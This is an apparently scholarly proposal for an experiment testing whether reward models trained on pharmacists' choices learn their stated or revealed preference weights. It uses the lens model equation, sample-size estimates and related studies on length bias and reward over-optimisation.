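The simulated judges should also make mistakes. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, reports that a reward model can very easily imitate simulated judges whose choices don't vary, and that over-optimisation then has unrealistic effects. Some of the simulated pharmacists could err at random and others favour the longer answer when tired. Dawes's condition for bootstrapping predicts that training will remove the random errors and keep the bias towards length.

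The mix of answers matters too when judges disagree. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a language model played three types of judge who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance in a description of Paris. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored the ones about romance highest. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions and trained a new reward model, it scored the descriptions about art highest, although the judges' priorities were the same. Researchers could find out how much this matters for the pharmacists by keeping the simulated judges the same and training reward models on their judgments of several mixes of answers.

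### What the pharmacists would do

Each pharmacist would compare pairs of answers in which the six cues vary independently, choose the better one, and rate how much better it is. A writer can add an error by replacing a true sentence with a false one of the same length, and can lengthen an answer without adding information by adding a sentence that repeats an earlier point. Other pharmacists would check that each edit changed only the intended cue.

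Judges would see some pairs again weeks later, with the order of the two answers swapped in half of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests measuring how consistent each judge is over time and across different question wordings and answer orders, then giving unreliable judges less weight in training. That weighting may be sensible for a commercial reward model, but in this experiment it would change whose judgments the model learned from. Researchers should therefore give every judge equal weight in training and use the repeats only to interpret the results.

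The pharmacists would also state their weights in several ways. They could divide 100 points among the cues, knowing how much each cue varies, and answer trade-off questions such as how many extra words would be as bad as one factual error. They could also try to pick out their own captured policy from a set, and colleagues who had watched their choices could guess their weights. Half the pharmacists would state their weights before and after judging, and the other half only afterwards, to show whether being asked changes their choices. The researchers should decide in advance which method is the main one, so that they can't later pick whichever came closest to the result they expected.

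### Two reward models from the same judges

The same pharmacists would also compare pairs of ordinary chatbot answers to the same questions. In these natural pairs, accuracy and length would probably be correlated. The researchers would train one reward model on the natural pairs and another on an equal number of independent pairs, starting from the same language model. If only the model trained on natural pairs had the wrong weights, correlated cues would be the likely cause. If both were wrong in the same way, the starting model might be the cause, since Christian and colleagues found that the starting model affects what a reward model prefers. Repeating the training with a different starting model would test this.

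*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also recommends training pairs that differ in one relevant quality at a time. Its mathematical argument relies on the assumption that the true reward depends only on certain qualities, just as Moya and colleagues assume that some hotel details are irrelevant. The researchers can't assume this in the pharmacists' experiment because they want to measure, among other things, how much weight the pharmacists give length. The pharmacists therefore have to label every pair themselves, including those that differ only in length.

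The researchers would then show new counterfactual pairs to the pharmacists and both reward models. If a language model made the edits, rewriting each answer twice would help cancel unwanted changes.

Finally, the researchers would train the same chatbot against each reward model and, at several stages of training, have the pharmacists compare the results without knowing which was which. In a toy example in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that was accurate for a system's early outputs quickly became less accurate as the outputs changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Testing at only one stage could miss the improvement or the decline.

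For each pair of chatbot answers, the pharmacists would say which one they prefer and which one better meets their stated criteria. The chatbot answers might also reveal a problem that didn't show up in the counterfactual pairs. If the pharmacists liked the answers less and less as the six cues improved, the chatbot would probably have made some unlisted feature worse.

### What each answer predicts

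In an invented example with only three of the cues, a pharmacist gives accuracy 60 points, plain wording 30 and length 10, but the pharmacist's choices reveal weights of 45, 15 and 40. The table shows what each view predicts for reward models trained on those choices. The last two columns give cosine similarities for the model trained on natural pairs.

| What the model learns | Weights from natural pairs (accuracy, wording, length) | Weights from independent pairs | Similarity to revealed weights | Similarity to stated weights |
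|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights | 45, 15, 40 | 45, 15, 40 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Stated weights | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 20, 10, 70 | 45, 15, 40 if correlated cues were the cause, otherwise still wrong | 0.84 | 0.44 |

A model with the stated weights and one that greatly overvalues length are equally similar to the pharmacist's revealed weights. If the cues are independent and normally distributed, each model would agree with the pharmacist's rule on about 82 per cent of pairs. On natural pairs where accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.8, the model that overvalues length would agree on 93 per cent and the other on 90. Researchers who looked only at accuracy on held-out choices could therefore prefer the worse model.

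One well-chosen pair of answers is enough to tell the three models apart. Suppose answer A is one standard deviation more accurate than answer B, B is one standard deviation longer, and both are worded equally plainly. A model with the revealed weights favors A by 5 points, one with the stated weights favors A by 50, and the model that overweights length favors B by 50.

The chatbots should differ too. One trained with the revealed weights would write answers that the pharmacist tends to choose, though they might be longer than the pharmacist would say they should be. One trained with the stated weights would meet the stated criteria better, but the pharmacist would choose its answers less often in direct comparisons. If all three cues were equally easy to change, a chatbot trained with weights of 20, 10 and 70 would achieve 84 per cent of the possible improvement as measured by the revealed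 weights, but only 44 per cent as measured by the stated ones.

A model that sees only choices has no obvious way to learn weights that the choices don't reveal. The language model it started from may have already learned from its training text what people say makes a good answer. That influence should shrink as the number of labels grows, which the researchers could check. If a pharmacist's stated and revealed weights were the same, the researchers could use that pharmacist's data to test whether the model had learned them, but not to decide between the first two answers, so the study would need some pharmacists whose stated and revealed weights differ.

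The result could also vary by cue. A reward model's weight might match the one the pharmacist stated for plain wording, match the one the choices revealed for length, and match neither for numbered lists.

### Separating weights from consistency

The lens model equation can show whether a reward model disagrees with a pharmacist because their weights differ or because the pharmacist is inconsistent. The researchers would apply it to the pharmacist's ratings of how much better one answer is than the other and to the differences between the reward model's scores for the two answers.

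Rₘ measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues predicts the reward model's score differences, and Rⱼ measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues predicts the pharmacist's ratings. When the cues are independent, G equals the similarity in the table above. The two invented pharmacists below agree equally well with a reward model, but for different reasons. C is zero in both cases, so rₐ is G × Rₘ × Rⱼ.

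| Pharmacist | G | Rₘ | Rⱼ | Correlation with the reward model, rₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the model, less consistent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Different weights, more consistent | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The repeated pairs help explain a low Rⱼ. If a pharmacist departs from the weighted sum only at random, the correlation between first and second ratings of the same pairs should be about Rⱼ squared, or 0.40 for the first pharmacist. If it were 0.80, the pharmacist would be following some rule quite consistently that the equation doesn't capture, perhaps because the rule uses an unlisted cue or because the effect of one cue depends on another. A C well above zero would indicate that the reward model had learned some of the same rule.

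### The lens model applied to language models

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applied a method based on the lens model to language models. It compared the weights that ten models and the European Court of Human Rights gave to 45 yes-or-no cues, using 1,000 decisions about the right to a fair trial. The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with more similar weights predicted the court's decisions more accurately. When the researchers told the models which cues the court had weighed heavily, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91.

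The results were much worse for historical German credit decisions. Five models had similarities between −0.25 and 0.06, and telling them the lender's weights raised none above 0.21. The models then gave more weight to cues such as loan length, but they didn't adopt the lender's weights for applicants' sex and foreign-worker status. Their statements were also a poor guide to their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 57 per cent of cases, although the models' decisions on average gave it slightly less weight than the lender did. All five models predicted the credit decisions at close to chance, so the task may have suited them badly.

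*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used the lens model equation to study whether language models can tell human writing from AI writing. For 300 short German chat messages, 34 cues such as word length predicted moderately well whether a person or an AI wrote each one (a multiple correlation of 0.56). The answers of four chat models had a G between −0.49 and −0.61, so these models tended to treat signs of human writing as signs of AI writing. One other model had a G of 0.37. Laubrock also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and these had a G of 0.69 to 0.78. The classifiers learned from the correct answers, so a high G is expected, but it shows that the information was present in models that answered wrongly.

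A reward model could fail in the same way, by representing factual errors accurately but giving them too little weight in its score. Training classifiers on the model's internal features would help distinguish this from a failure to represent errors at all.

In another of Laubrock's experiments, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training improved its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. The cues that identify AI writing in news are misleading in chats. The pharmacists' experiment should therefore test the reward model on some kinds of question that are absent from its training data, since it could have the right weights for questions about doses and the wrong ones for questions about side effects.

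### Noise and sample size

The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the best available guide to how consistent the pharmacists might be. People preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent (34 of 46) where they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 78 per cent. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

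The retest rate gives a rough idea of how many comparisons each pharmacist would have to make. If q is the probability that a judge prefers one of the two answers, q(1 − q) averages 0.16 when 32 per cent of choices change. If the cues vary independently, the standard error of a weight after N comparisons is then at least about

SE = 1 / √(0.16 × N)

where the weight is the change in the Bradley-Terry score for each standard deviation of difference between the answers. The standard error is 0.25 with 100 comparisons and 0.10 with 600, and somewhat larger for heavily weighted cues.

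For a judge this consistent, the revealed weights in the example would be about 1.3 for accuracy, 0.4 for wording and 1.2 for length. The stated weights would be about 1.6, 0.8 and 0.3. A hundred comparisons would be enough to detect the difference between the two length weights, but would not reliably detect the smaller difference for wording. Six hundred should be enough for both.

Noise also makes a perfect reward model look imperfect. If a judge's weights on six cues are estimated from 100 comparisons, a model with exactly the judge's true weights would have a similarity of about 0.96 to the estimates, rising to 0.99 with 600 comparisons. Language models are much easier to measure because they can judge many more pairs. Cao and colleagues estimated each model's weights from two separate halves of its judgments and found reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. When they fitted weights to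 recorded preferences, accuracy improved little beyond 128 to 256 labels per dataset, but this experiment may need more labels than that because accuracy can level off while the weights are still wrong.

The reward models need even more data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on a single user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. If each of 20 pharmacists judged 600 natural pairs, 600 independent pairs and 100 repeats, at two minutes each, the judging would take almost 900 hours, not counting any assessment of chatbots. Pooling the pharmacists' choices would give each reward model 12,000 labels. Christian and colleagues needed far more to remove most of the starting model's influence, but tests with the simulated judges would show whether 12,000 is enough here. If a reward model couldn't recover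 known weights from that many simulated choices, its failure to recover the pharmacists' weights would mean little.

### What the design cannot settle

The experiment could show that a pharmacist and a reward model respond to something outside the list of six cues, but not what it is. To look for it, researchers could extract candidate features from the natural pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with preference datasets, and test them in a second round, but they would never know that the list was complete. Weller and Barkett acknowledge the same limit in their study, where a different set of cues could have changed the measured weights and the conclusions.

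Another difficulty is that rules can change with context. A pharmacist may want a short answer about a missed dose and a long one about side effects. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another. Researchers could estimate separate weights for each kind of question, but they would need several hundred comparisons for each kind and would have to guess in advance which differences between questions matter. The pharmacists might also judge differently when a real patient is waiting.

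The experiment also couldn't determine which weights a reward model should learn. Asking the pharmacists to resolve conflicts between their stated and revealed weights would help, but their answers could be inaccurate for the same reasons as their original statements. Patients might also prefer different weights than the pharmacists do. In the German credit decisions, a model that perfectly matched the lender's revealed weights would have given weight to applicants' sex and foreign-worker status. Whether a model should do that is a moral and legal question, which a more precise estimate of the weights wouldn't answer.
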